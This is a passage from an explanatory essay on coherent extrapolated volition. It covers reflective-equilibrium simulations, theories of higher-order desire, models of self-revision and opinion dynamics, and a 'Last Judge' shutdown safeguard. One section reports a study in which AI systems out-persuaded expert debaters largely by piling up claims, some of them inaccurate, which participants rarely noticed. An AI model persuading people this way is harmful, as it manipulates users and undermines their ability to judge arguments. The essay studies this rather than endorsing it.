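- the deductively valid arguments that connect these sentences;
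- the person's initial commitments $C_0$, which are the sentences he accepts at the start;
- three weights, which determine how much he cares about each of the goals below.

His commitments $C$ can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contain a contradiction that shows up only once he follows the arguments. A theory $T$ is a set of sentences from the pool that he uses as principles, and it has to be fully consistent.

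The model has three goals. Account measures how closely the person's commitments match what his theory implies. It falls if he accepts something that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and also if the theory implies something he hasn't accepted. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness falls when he denies or drops something he believed at the start, but he can add new beliefs for free. The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one:

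$$Z(C, T \mid C_0) = \alpha_A\,\text{account}(C,T) + \alpha_S\,\text{systematicity}(T) + \alpha_F\,\text{faithfulness}(C \mid C_0)$$

The person first keeps his commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest score. Then he keeps that theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest score. He repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives a small example. Suppose a person believes a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters. He also believes a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, but someone on a bridge must not push a fat man in front of the trolley to save the five. He then considers the principle that a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle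 implies his beliefs about the judge and the bridge, but it also implies that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, he adopts the principle and changes his mind about the bystander. His three original judgments didn't contradict each other, but he gives one up because a single principle covers the other two and these weights reward simplicity. So the procedure does more than repair inconsistencies, and someone who values simplicity less may reasonably think it changes too much.

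Giving more weight to faithfulness makes reflective equilibrium more conservative. Brandt, whose therapy for desires relied on facts and logic, complained in 1985 that the method was too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative it is depends on the weights. They leave open whether the weights are fixed by the method, vary with the topic, or can be chosen by each person. An AI that extrapolated someone's volition this way would have to settle that question, because different weights can give different volitions for the same person.

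### Whether longer thought leads to agreement

In this model, a revision never lowers the score, and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always stops. It can stop too early, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, and a better combination may require changing both at once. Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random starting points, and it reached the highest possible score 95% of the time. In 75% of those cases, the theory also implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else, which they call a full reflective equilibrium.

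Freivogel tested whether different starting points lead to the same equilibrium. He generated 13,000 random patterns of arguments among seven sentences and tried two random sets of initial commitments for each. Of these 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those led to exactly one. The other 3,181 (about 23%) each led to more than one, because some revisions tied for the best score and the process could follow any of them.

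Two starting points usually led to different results. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point had exactly one full equilibrium, only 648 (27%) reached the same one.

The process can still help resolve disagreements. Freivogel also checked how often two people could combine their commitments without contradiction. The share of pairs that could rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end, although 17% of the pairs that began as compatible became incompatible. In a separate test with 30 patterns of arguments, a typical pattern had 870 starting points that reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria between them. However, for every sentence in every pattern, at least one equilibrium included it and at least one included its negation, which is discouraging for anyone who wants reflection to settle a particular moral question.

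A different model makes the prospects look worse. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates groups of ten people who consider cases one at a time, somewhat as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each person has a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and has intuitions about some of them. When the rule clashes with an intuition, the person can drop the intuition, change the rule, make it stricter or looser, or put the case off.

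When the ten people started from different rules, they ended up with almost ten different equilibria on average. They often diverged even if they all started from the same rule, because each clash can be resolved in several ways and earlier decisions restrict later ones. People with more intuitions diverged more, since they had more clashes to resolve. The groups agreed fairly well only when their members had almost everything in common, including their starting rule, their habits for handling clashes and the order in which they considered the cases. The people in the model never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect they would agree more if they did.

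These percentages don't apply directly to real people. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four variants of the 2021 model over a wide range of settings. They drew no general conclusion about how well the variants perform because the results depended so much on details like the number of sentences and the weights. A realistic topic might also involve more than a hundred sentences rather than seven, which leaves more room for ties.

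A forum comment on *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* raises two worries about the human version. A person might have several equilibria, depending on the order in which he considers arguments, or he might have none because he keeps wandering from one position to another. The simulations lend some support to the idea that there are several. They aren't evidence about wandering either way, because in both models the person is guaranteed to settle down eventually. (Baumgaertner and Lassiter ensure this by deleting a person's intuition about a postponed case before he considers it again.)

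If real people are at all like this, a year of thought would often increase the spread in someone's volition. The AI would then have several candidate answers and no reason within the extrapolation to prefer one. Yudkowsky advises leaving the options open in that case.

### Arguments that merely change minds

In the 2021 model, all the arguments are valid and present from the start. Real people hear new arguments, and not all of these are good. If a long talk persuades Yudkowsky's man to give up his revenge on the rival family, it matters whether the talk gave him a good reason or just wore him down.

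An AI that searched for everything that could change a person's mind would also find things that aren't arguments. The LessWrong page on extrapolated volition gives the example of rotating patterns of pixels that effectively hack a human brain. The page therefore uses conditions that people themselves would endorse to separate "valid arguments" from "arguments that merely change our minds".

Logic can help with only part of this. Baumgaertner and Lassiter give the example of someone who believes in maximizing average well-being and then hears an argument that eugenics would do so. Even if the argument is valid, it shows only that he can't accept all of its premises and still reject its conclusion. He could accept eugenics, give up his principle, or deny that eugenics would have this effect. Like the man with the pizza, he knows that something has to change but not what. Many moral arguments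 also aren't deductive. If someone compares a father's plans for his daughter to a debt she never agreed to, there is no formal test of whether the comparison is apt.

Relying on what people would endorse still requires a standard, because people already use standards to decide what to endorse. A man who trusts only arguments from his own church might endorse a filter that excludes all other arguments. The AI could instead use the filter he would endorse after hearing more arguments, but it would first have to choose which arguments to let him hear, and how.

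This circularity may not matter much for extreme cases. Almost anyone would reject brain-hacking pixels, threats or sleep deprivation, with or without reflection. Ordinary influences such as eloquence, repetition and good timing, which people both complain about and use, are harder to judge. One could count only arguments that still persuade people when they are reworded, presented in a different order and followed by a reply from the other side. That seems like a sensible minimum, but a bad argument that appeals to a common human weakness could pass it.

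There is some fairly discouraging evidence on whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones if they hear enough of both. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, chatted by text with an AI system or a human who argued for that position, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

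The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to research them, and could win cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points out of 100 relative to the control group, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate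 correlated at just 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

The researchers checked whether claims were accurate, not whether arguments were valid, so this is indirect evidence about reasoning. Still, if people don't react to false claims, they probably don't reliably react to bad inferences either.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why the number of claims matters, so a more charitable reading is also possible. Participants may have been reasoning tolerably well if each claim added a little weight, or if a longer list was more likely to contain the one point they cared about. Or they may have just taken the length of the list as a sign that the case was strong. Either way, they heard only one side. Yudkowsky's condition is that people consider all the arguments, so an opponent with equal time might cancel out much of the effect. But the AI would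 still have to decide what counts as equal time, and if the number of claims alone persuades people, that decision could determine the result.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. So someone's volition after a fourteen-minute conversation, the median length, may be quite different from their volition the following year. Counting only changes that last would not solve this, because it would have screened out the human persuaders but not the persuaders who relied on volume.

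### The farmer thinks it over

Suppose the farmer knows all the relevant facts, including that his nephew would love to farm the land, and still wants his daughter to take over. He now gets a year to think, with no new information.

He might first work out that she could own the land, rent it to a neighbour and go on teaching. That would give her some income and avoid a sale. If he is happy with this, he wanted her return as a means to her security and to keeping the land. If he isn't, his remaining reason is that she belongs there, and he has to defend that claim on its own.

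As he compares the options, he may find that his preferences form a circle. He prefers his daughter to the neighbour because she is family, the neighbour to his nephew because the neighbour is the better farmer, and his nephew to his daughter because his nephew wants to do it. Each preference makes sense on its own. To get out of the circle, he has to decide how much family, skill and willingness matter relative to each other, which he has never done before. He may be making up an answer rather than discovering something he already wanted.

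He also thinks that a man down the road was wrong to pressure his son into staying, and that his own sister was right to leave and become a nurse. The principle that grown children should choose their own work would explain both opinions, but it also implies that he should leave his daughter alone. If he cares a lot about having one simple principle, he gives up his wish, but if he cares more about keeping his original beliefs, he might decide that an only daughter is an exception. He could reach either conclusion after a year of thought without contradicting himself.

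Then his wife tells him that a gift isn't really a gift if his daughter has to spend her life looking after it. She makes this point in several ways over the evening, and around midnight he agrees. By breakfast he has changed his mind back. Yudkowsky's simple rule for people trying to help each other is that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it." An AI extrapolating the farmer's volition couldn't stop there, because it would have to decide whether he was thinking more clearly at midnight or at breakfast.

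## Being more the people we wish we were: self-endorsed change of character

Many people have traits they would get rid of if they could, such as a quick temper or a habit of envying their friends. Under the condition "were more the people we wished we were", the AI changes a person's character in the direction he would choose, and then checks which of his desires remain. If a desire disappears, it depended on a trait he disowns. The condition therefore tests whether a person would keep a desire if he had the choice.

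Yudkowsky uses "humane" to mean what humans wish they were, as distinct from "human", which is what they are. He wants an extrapolated volition to include people's hope of being humane, because they may not want an AI to do things in their name that their future selves will predictably regret.

### Fred's wish to murder Steve

Suppose Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve, but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone would be helping Fred by murdering Steve for him. Yudkowsky would refuse on ethical grounds anyway, but his question is whether the murder would count as help. This version is fairly easy, since Fred has already sided against the desire.

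In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says it's because Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. The AI can look inside Fred's mind, and it finds the following:

1. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
2. He hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone.
3. His wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth.
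4. He actually wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and the rest is rationalization.
5. With less hatred in him, he would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self.

Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. The prediction about later years shows that Fred's ideal is more than a passing mood and doesn't depend on the myth.

Fred may not need a change of character to reach the same conclusion. He believes that hatred is no reason to kill, so if he discovered that hatred was his reason, he might call off the murder while still hating Steve. But he might also soon find a new rationalization, because the hatred that produced the old one would still be there. Reducing the hatred tests whether anything else supports the plan. If Steve really does hurt people, a calmer Fred might still want to stop him, though probably not by killing him.

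Yudkowsky calls this a medium-distance volition, one that Fred wouldn't accept without a lot of persuading. Yudkowsky doesn't explain the label further, but it seems right. Accepting this volition would be much harder for Fred than looking into box B, because he now thinks he is protecting people. He would have to accept that he has been deceiving himself, and then imagine how Steve would look to him without an emotion that he feels very strongly.

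Yudkowsky suspects that part of the difficulty is unfamiliarity. If people routinely modified their own minds, Fred's predictable regret afterwards might seem as simple as regretting the choice of the wrong box, and the distance would be short. But if a pill made a brave man timid, he might be horrified by his earlier courage, and that regret alone wouldn't show that he had been wrong to be brave. Fred's later regret counts for more because he wanted the change before he underwent it.

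An ideal can also make someone's volition more or less predictable. Yudkowsky imagines a person who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be may be uncertain about millions of smaller decisions that depend on that choice.

### Desires about desires

Philosophers had terms for this kind of wish long before CEV. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not have such a desire a second-order desire. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves him to act. If he wants a particular desire to be his will, he has a second-order volition.

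A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt describes a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to feel a real desire for the drug, but he doesn't want to take the drug, and might even arrange things so that he can't.

Frankfurt then compares two addicts who always give in to the same craving. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. The other is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone with no second-order volitions. He may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by this desire. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults can be wanton some of the time. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition.

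The unwilling addict, the willing addict and the wanton all take the drug. Making each man more the person he wishes he were would remove the unwilling addict's craving and leave the willing addict's alone. The wanton's craving would survive too, because he has no opinion about it. An AI should probably not treat this as endorsement. The willing addict does endorse his craving, but that shows only that he likes being the way he is. He might feel differently if he knew what the drug was doing to his liver, but that would be a separate test, of his beliefs.

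In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1989) argues that to value something is to desire to desire it (a second-order desire). Something is a value, on his account, if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis points out that this definition leaves open which conditions are ideal and who the people are. CEV could be read as one answer to both questions, with the conditions taken from its formula and all of humanity as the people.

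On this account, Fred desires Steve's death but doesn't value it, at least if he would rather not have the desire. Frankfurt's physician is a problem for the account, because he desires to desire the drug but surely doesn't value taking it. The account would presumably have to exclude cases where someone wants a desire only for a further purpose, such as treating patients.

A wish about character is also broader than a wish about one desire. Fred wants to be free of hatred, but his hatred may cause dozens of his other wants, including some he has never thought about. If the AI reduces it, he may lose interest in a feud he enjoyed or a joke he used to tell. He endorsed the change in general without having a chance to consider each of its effects.

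### Why the higher desire should win

Fred's wish to be free of hatred is about his own desires, while his wish to kill Steve is only about Steve. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why this difference should give the first wish any authority over the second. Second-order desires are still desires, so when they conflict with first-order ones, they just add to the competing desires, and a person might not care which of his second-order desires wins. He could appeal to a third-order desire, but the same question arises about that one.

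The number of levels of desire an AI consults can change what it does. Suppose a man is ashamed of his temper and wishes he were calmer. He also thinks his shame is left over from a strict childhood and wishes he could be rid of it. An AI that consults only his second-order desires will make him calmer. If it also consults his third-order desires, it may remove the shame and leave his temper as it is.

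Frankfurt anticipated the regress and answered that a person can end it without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one of his first-order desires. This commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further questions about them remain. Watson thinks that this is arbitrary after all, because deciding to stop asking questions doesn't explain why the desire a person stopped at is more truly his own than the others. According to the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles put more weight on identifying wholeheartedly with some of one's desires, and his concern shifted from moral appraisal towards an ideal of psychic health. Wholeheartedness may well be healthy, but it doesn't make a desire good, since a person can wholeheartedly want revenge.

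Watson himself thinks the important difference is between desiring something and judging it to be good. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value at all in injuring the man, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh, but he wants to do it anyway.

Judgments of this kind are mostly about actions. People usually ask what is worth doing before they ask which of their desires they want to act on. So Fred first judges that hatred is a bad reason to kill, and his wish to be free of hatred follows from that judgment. On Watson's account, the wish has authority because it comes from that judgment, not because it is about another desire.

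This seems like an improvement, since it tells the AI to ask why a person has an ideal. Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that the person would describe, in a cool moment and without self-deception, as making up a good and defensible life. This excludes some feelings that resemble moral judgments. For example, a person might feel guilty about moving away from his family purely because of how he grew up, without thinking he has any reason to stay. Watson classes this guilt with hunger and anger, because it can persist whatever the person thinks.

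However, the AI still has to identify the cool moment. Watson notes that a desire can influence a person's judgment, so that he thinks its object is worth pursuing but stops thinking so once the desire passes. He also admits that it is something of a fiction that most people have a worked-out conception of a good life. And a person can't step back from all his values at once, because he can reject some of them only by relying on others. So the operation has to start from the ideals the person already has, including the bad ones, rather than from a neutral point of view.

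### When the disowned impulse is the better one

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up among people who think that helping a slave escape is stealing, and he thinks so too. His conscience bothers him so much that he sets off to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black, he can't do it, and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames his weakness.

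If an AI made Huck more like the person he wishes he were at that moment, it would give him the nerve to follow his conscience, and Jim would go back to slavery. Huck soon shrugs off his guilt, so his ideal is less settled than Fred's. But a more earnest boy with the same upbringing might have wished for years that he had been strong enough to report Jim.

Fred and Huck each have an impulse that conflicts with their considered view of right and wrong. The view is better than the impulse in Fred's case but worse in Huck's. The operation can't distinguish the two cases because it tests only whether a want fits the person's ideals.

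Huck's conscience probably rests on ignorance and bad arguments, so he would abandon it if he knew more and thought longer. But the correction would then come from the added knowledge and thought, and a change of character is safe only for someone whose ideals they have already corrected.

Watson's distinction would let us discount Huck's guilt if it were only a product of his upbringing, but Huck also believes that helping a slave escape is wrong. He would say so if asked in a cool moment, and he has no rival principle, only his affection for Jim. By Watson's definition, then, his values count against doing the right thing.

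A better reply might be that Huck also wants to be a loyal friend. If so, his ideals conflict, and the AI looked at only one of them. But considering both saves Jim only if the loyal ideal is stronger.

Yudkowsky's restatement leaves open which parts of the self should control which others, and the condition is hard to apply without an answer. More self-control would free the unwilling addict from his craving, but it would have made Huck betray his friend.

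Yudkowsky considered biasing the procedure towards positive emotions, so that it extrapolated compassion but not hatred. He objects that a human has to decide which emotions are positive, and he would rather extrapolate people's ability to make that decision than guess its result. This avoids making the programmers' morals permanent. It also means that if a man pities his enemy and wishes to be more hard-hearted, the AI will extrapolate him as he wishes to be.

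### What happens when people revise themselves repeatedly

Someone who becomes more like the person he wished to be may find that his wishes have changed. A simple model shows what can happen. Let $t$ be the strength of a trait, such as leniency, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $f(t)$ be the strength that a person with strength $t$ wishes for. The AI gives him the strength he wishes for, asks him again, and repeats:

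$$t_{n+1} = f(t_n)$$

Suppose $f(t) = 0.3 + 0.5t$, and he starts at 0.2. He wishes for 0.4. Once he is at 0.4, he wishes for 0.5, then 0.55, and so on. He settles at 0.6, where $t = 0.3 + 0.5t$ and he no longer wants to change. Each round halves the remaining gap, so he would end up at 0.6 from any starting point.

Even in this encouraging case, it is unclear which result should count. The original man asked for 0.4 and might think 0.6 too soft. He approved only the first step, and his later selves approved the rest. Yudkowsky allows this repetition as long as the AI tracks the increasing distance, but he insists that the wiser self can't supply the definition of wisdom that the process starts from.

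Now suppose $f(t) = 1 - t$, so that lenient people wish they were strict and strict people wish they were lenient. Someone who starts at 0.2 wishes for 0.8, and once he is there, he wishes for 0.2 again. He alternates between the two forever and never reaches 0.5, the strength that would satisfy him.

He would approach 0.5 if the AI moved him only part of the way each time. With a quarter of the wished-for change at each step, he goes from 0.2 to 0.35, then to 0.425, and so on. So whether this man has a stable ideal character may depend on the size of the steps, which he probably has no opinion about. For any rule of the form $f(t) = a + bt$, full steps converge from every starting point if $b$ is strictly between −1 and 1, and smaller steps can converge in some of the other cases.

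A curved rule can produce something more worrying. Take $f(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3$, which means that people who have more than half the trait want even more of it, and people who have less than half want even less:

| Start | After one revision | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 1 |

Two people who began quite close become opposites, though both endorsed every step. The model is crude, since real people have many traits that affect each other. But it shows that endorsing every step doesn't guarantee that the process will stop, or that similar people will end up similar.

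### If only 20% of people want to be nice

All of this assumes that people wish to be better in some recognisable sense. Yudkowsky worries that most may not. In his scenario, only 20% of the population is nice, cares about being nice, or would become nice when extrapolated, and everyone else is, in his word, a bastard. That 20% might be enough to account for all the famous examples of kindness in history.

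The other 80% would not vote for a future in which they suffered, out of ordinary selfishness. But they might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, since this would not harm the voters. They might also exclude the kind minority from the vote, or make sure its members grew up selfish too.

This condition requires only that people want to be kind, even if they aren't yet. A spiteful man who is ashamed of his spite would become kinder, while a contented egoist would stay as he is. So a survey of how people behave wouldn't settle the worry, and asking them about their ideals might not either. If everyone followed the rule that leads to 0.6, their initial selfishness wouldn't matter. But under the curved rule, if 80% of people began below one half, those people's kindness would shrink to nothing. To know which rule is closer to the truth, the AI would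 have to predict how people's ideals change as they change.

Yudkowsky thinks most people probably wish to be better, because the wish looks universal across cultures. He calls his own argument "worthless reasoning" because it rests on intuition, and adds that people of below-average kindness don't often get into the history books. He also notes that the standard by which people call each other bastards must come from a human mind. If someone imagines a cruel future and recoils from it, the AI would include that ability to recoil in what it extrapolates. This is a reasonable answer to someone who despises everyone equally, but it doesn't help if few people have that ability.

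Elsewhere he offers a reason why kind wishes might have more influence than their number alone would give them. Hatreds tend to cancel out because each side in a conflict hates the other, while people who love everyone want compatible things. That may be true of hatred, but selfish people can also agree on a rule that harms none of them.

Yudkowsky concedes that the bad outcome is "a real possibility" but refuses to change the procedure to rule it out. Any such change would add complexity and might exclude something wiser than the programmers understood. He sees no point in using CEV if they adjust it until it gives the answer they like. For the same reason, he dislikes the suggestion that kinder and wiser people should get more votes. Even the best people may not be good enough, so they would need extrapolating too, and then one might as well extrapolate everyone.

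But he lets the programmers switch it off. They could appoint what he calls a Last Judge, a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. If the answer is no, they might start again from an idealized generic human, perhaps one made more altruistic. He would allow about three attempts, because someone who kept trying until he liked the result would be choosing the outcome himself.

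The restatement raises the imagined share of selfish people to 90% and describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI first extrapolates everyone, then the project's contributors separately. The contributors' extrapolated volition can accept or reject the general result but can't edit it. If the result is rejected, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. This version is subject to the same approval, and a second rejection shuts the AI down.

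Yudkowsky defends the exclusion as poetic justice: if it is acceptable to act without regard for others, the selfish can't complain when someone disregards them. This answers the selfish but doesn't show that the filter is correct. The filter also comes close to what he warned against in 2004, because the programmers choose a moral trait and remove people's wants for lacking it. He may be right that some such filter is necessary, but if so, people's own wishes about their character aren't always a good enough guide to how an AI should improve them.

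### The farmer wishes to be steadfast and lenient

The farmer wishes he could stop interfering in his children's lives. He also wishes he were as steadfast as his great-grandfather, who kept the farm through several terrible years when everyone told him to sell. He has never thought of these wishes as conflicting, but they do now, because a more lenient man would let his daughter stay in town, while a more steadfast one would keep trying to bring her home.

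His want disappears if the AI makes him only more lenient, and gets stronger if it makes him only more steadfast. The AI might strengthen both traits equally, but then he could end up as torn as before. He may have no higher-order desire about which he would rather be. If he has one, it may change from day to day. After an argument with his daughter he wishes he were gentler, and after a week of being gentle he feels he is letting the farm slip away.

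The AI could ask where each ideal came from. If he admires steadfastness only because his father praised it, and he can't say what is good about it when it makes his daughter miserable, then on Watson's view it isn't one of his values. But he might answer that the farm exists because someone was stubborn, and that the farm gave his daughter a home and an education. His wish to be lenient could likewise have come from his wife, or from a desire to avoid quarrels.

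The farmer could also work out a more precise ideal. His great-grandfather was stubborn with banks and bad weather but, as far as anyone knows, never told a grown child where to live. The farmer might decide that he wants to be steadfast about the land and lenient with his daughter. He would then keep the farm going for as long as he could and stop asking her to come home.

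## Growing up farther together: social development

Yudkowsky explains the condition "had grown up farther together" with the example of a person who makes all his decisions alone in a padded cell, and who would probably end up very strange. People predictably interact with other people, so an AI that extrapolated someone in isolation would be consulting a version of that person that was never going to exist.

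He also hopes that being around others makes people nicer, and wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that contribute to this. He gives no examples, but two are that friends can tease someone out of a grudge, and that it's harder to cheat a neighbour you have to keep living next to.

Yudkowsky's discussion of infants shows how much development depends on others. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, and he remarks that the idea that it should comes only from genes and human parents. If an AI extrapolated the baby from its own mind alone, the result might be a vastly more capable infant rather than an adult. It seems to him that this takes philosophy too far, though he allows that a later civilization might disagree.

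Other people can also make someone worse. Yudkowsky therefore adds that our extrapolated volition may judge some "memetic dynamics" (ways ideas spread from person to person) not worth extrapolating. His example is a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. The condition can therefore leave out propaganda and feuds that a forecast of the next fifty years would include.

This proviso works against his first reason, because each social force the AI leaves out makes the extrapolated people less like the ones who would really exist. It also has the same problem as filters on arguments, since the people whose wishes decide what to leave out have grown up under those same forces. A man who has watched trash-talk TV all his life may see nothing wrong with it.

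### Growing up and growing up together

The condition combines two changes. The first is growing up, in which time and experience change people. Some of their passions fade, they take on responsibilities, and they learn how their decisions turned out. The second is mutual influence, as people who grow up together argue with, copy and get used to each other.

The growing-up condition tests whether a want would last beyond one stage of life. Yudkowsky imagines a society that requires a 6-year-old to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding what kind of mind to become. Few people would object to that, but it's less obvious that a man's wishes at ninety should overrule his wishes at sixty, since people lose things with age as well as gain them.

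The social part tests whether a want depends on the people someone spends time with. A man may want a large wedding only because everyone he knows had one. This part can also show whether someone would still want something after hearing what the people it affects think of it.

Let $W(t, S)$ be what a person wants after $t$ more years in social surroundings $S$. Comparing $W(0, S)$ with $W(30, S)$ shows the effect of growing up for 30 more years in the same surroundings. Comparing $W(30, S)$ with $W(30, S')$ shows the effect of different surroundings over the same 30 years.

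The padded cell removes social influence, but it isn't a neutral control, because thirty years of solitude would also change a person a great deal. Nobody matures normally without other people, so the test can show only how someone's wants vary with the company he keeps. Yudkowsky speaks of growing up farther "with you all", which suggests everyone, but nobody can get to know billions of people. The AI would therefore have to predict or decide who meets whom.

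### Agreement by averaging

The simulated thinkers in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's work never spoke to each other. Models of opinion dynamics, by contrast, mostly leave out the reasons for an opinion and track only how people influence each other.

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number, and in every round each person adopts a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including his own. Suppose A starts at 0 and B at 1. A gives his own opinion a weight of 0.8 and B's a weight of 0.2, while B gives her own 0.6 and A's 0.4:

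$$A_{t+1} = 0.8A_t + 0.2B_t, \qquad B_{t+1} = 0.4A_t + 0.6B_t$$

| Round | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.376 | 0.064 |
| Eventually | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Each round leaves 40% of the gap, so they approach agreement quickly. If $p$ is the weight A gives to B's opinion and $q$ is the weight B gives to A's, they settle at

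$$\frac{q A_0 + p B_0}{p + q} = \frac{0.4 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1}{0.6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A has twice as much influence on the result as B because B listens to A twice as much as A listens to B. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) says that "influence comes from being listened to". If A and B had started with each other's opinions, they would have settled at 2/3. The formula does not depend on which of them is right. With more people, someone also gains influence when influential people listen to him.

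If there is a fact to discover, averaging can still work very well. Suppose 101 people estimate the value of a field, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of $10,000. If they have equal influence, the error in their consensus has a standard deviation of about $1,000. If one person has half the influence and the others share the rest equally, it is about $5,000, and adding more people would hardly help. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) proves more generally that a form of egalitarianism is enough for a group to learn the truth with high probability.

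But this defence of averaging assumes that the starting opinions are noisy measurements of the same thing. Two people who disagree about whether children owe their parents a career may not be measuring anything. If they aren't, equal influence would still be fairer than unequal influence, but it wouldn't make the average correct.

### When people stop listening

DeGroot's model makes agreement look too easy. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), show that people with fixed weights reach consensus if any two of them give some weight to a common third person. Separate groups that listen only to their own members can each agree internally without agreeing with one another. The psychologist Robert Abelson complained in 1964 that nearly every model of this kind ended in universal agreement, and asked what "on earth" one would have to assume to get a lasting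 split.

One reason people may not reach agreement is that they stay attached to their original opinions. Hegselmann and Krause give an example, taken from Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, of four people whose opinions start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The third listens to nobody, and the others keep some attachment to where they began. They end up at 60, 60, 75 and 75. If they weighted one another's opinions the same way as before but had no attachment to their starting points, all four would end up at 75, because the third never moves.

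People can also become less open to each other's views over time. Suppose one person stays at 0 and another, who stands at 1 in round 2, gives his view less weight in each later round. If the weight in round $t$ is $1/t$, she still approaches 0. If it is $1/t^2$, she approaches only 1/2, so the two never agree, however long they talk.

In the bounded-confidence model, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. In each round, person $i$ takes a plain average of all the opinions within a distance $\epsilon$ of his, counting himself:

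$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |x_i - x_j| \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Five people start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.25, the first three agree on 0.2 after two rounds, and the other two have already agreed on 0.9. Neither group can hear the other, so they stay there. If $\epsilon$ is 0.4, the person at 0.4 can hear the one at 0.8, and everyone agrees on about 0.46 after five rounds.

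*On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) states the general result that the process always stops after finitely many rounds, and that any two people then either agree exactly or differ by more than $\epsilon$. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a similar model in which people meet in pairs also ends in either consensus or separate clusters too far apart to influence each other.

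Making people slightly more open-minded can sometimes break up an agreement. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023), Hegselmann describes the transitions as "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic" as openness ($\epsilon$) grows. He admits that he and Krause wrongly suggested in 2002 that a little more openness always brings people a little closer together.

These models are far too simple to predict what humanity would want, but they show how much the word "together" leaves unspecified. The same people with the same starting opinions can end up in one camp or two, depending on who listens to whom and how different a view has to be before they ignore it. An AI could try to predict these habits from how people behave now, or use the habits people wish they had, but if it chose the habits itself, it would be choosing part of the outcome.

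### What discussion did in Colorado

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) report an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado in ten groups, most with six members. Some groups came from mainly liberal Boulder and the others from mainly conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

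The discussions mainly made people more extreme. The liberals moved further left on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. In the working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that the discussions widened the division between the two cities and made views within each group more alike.

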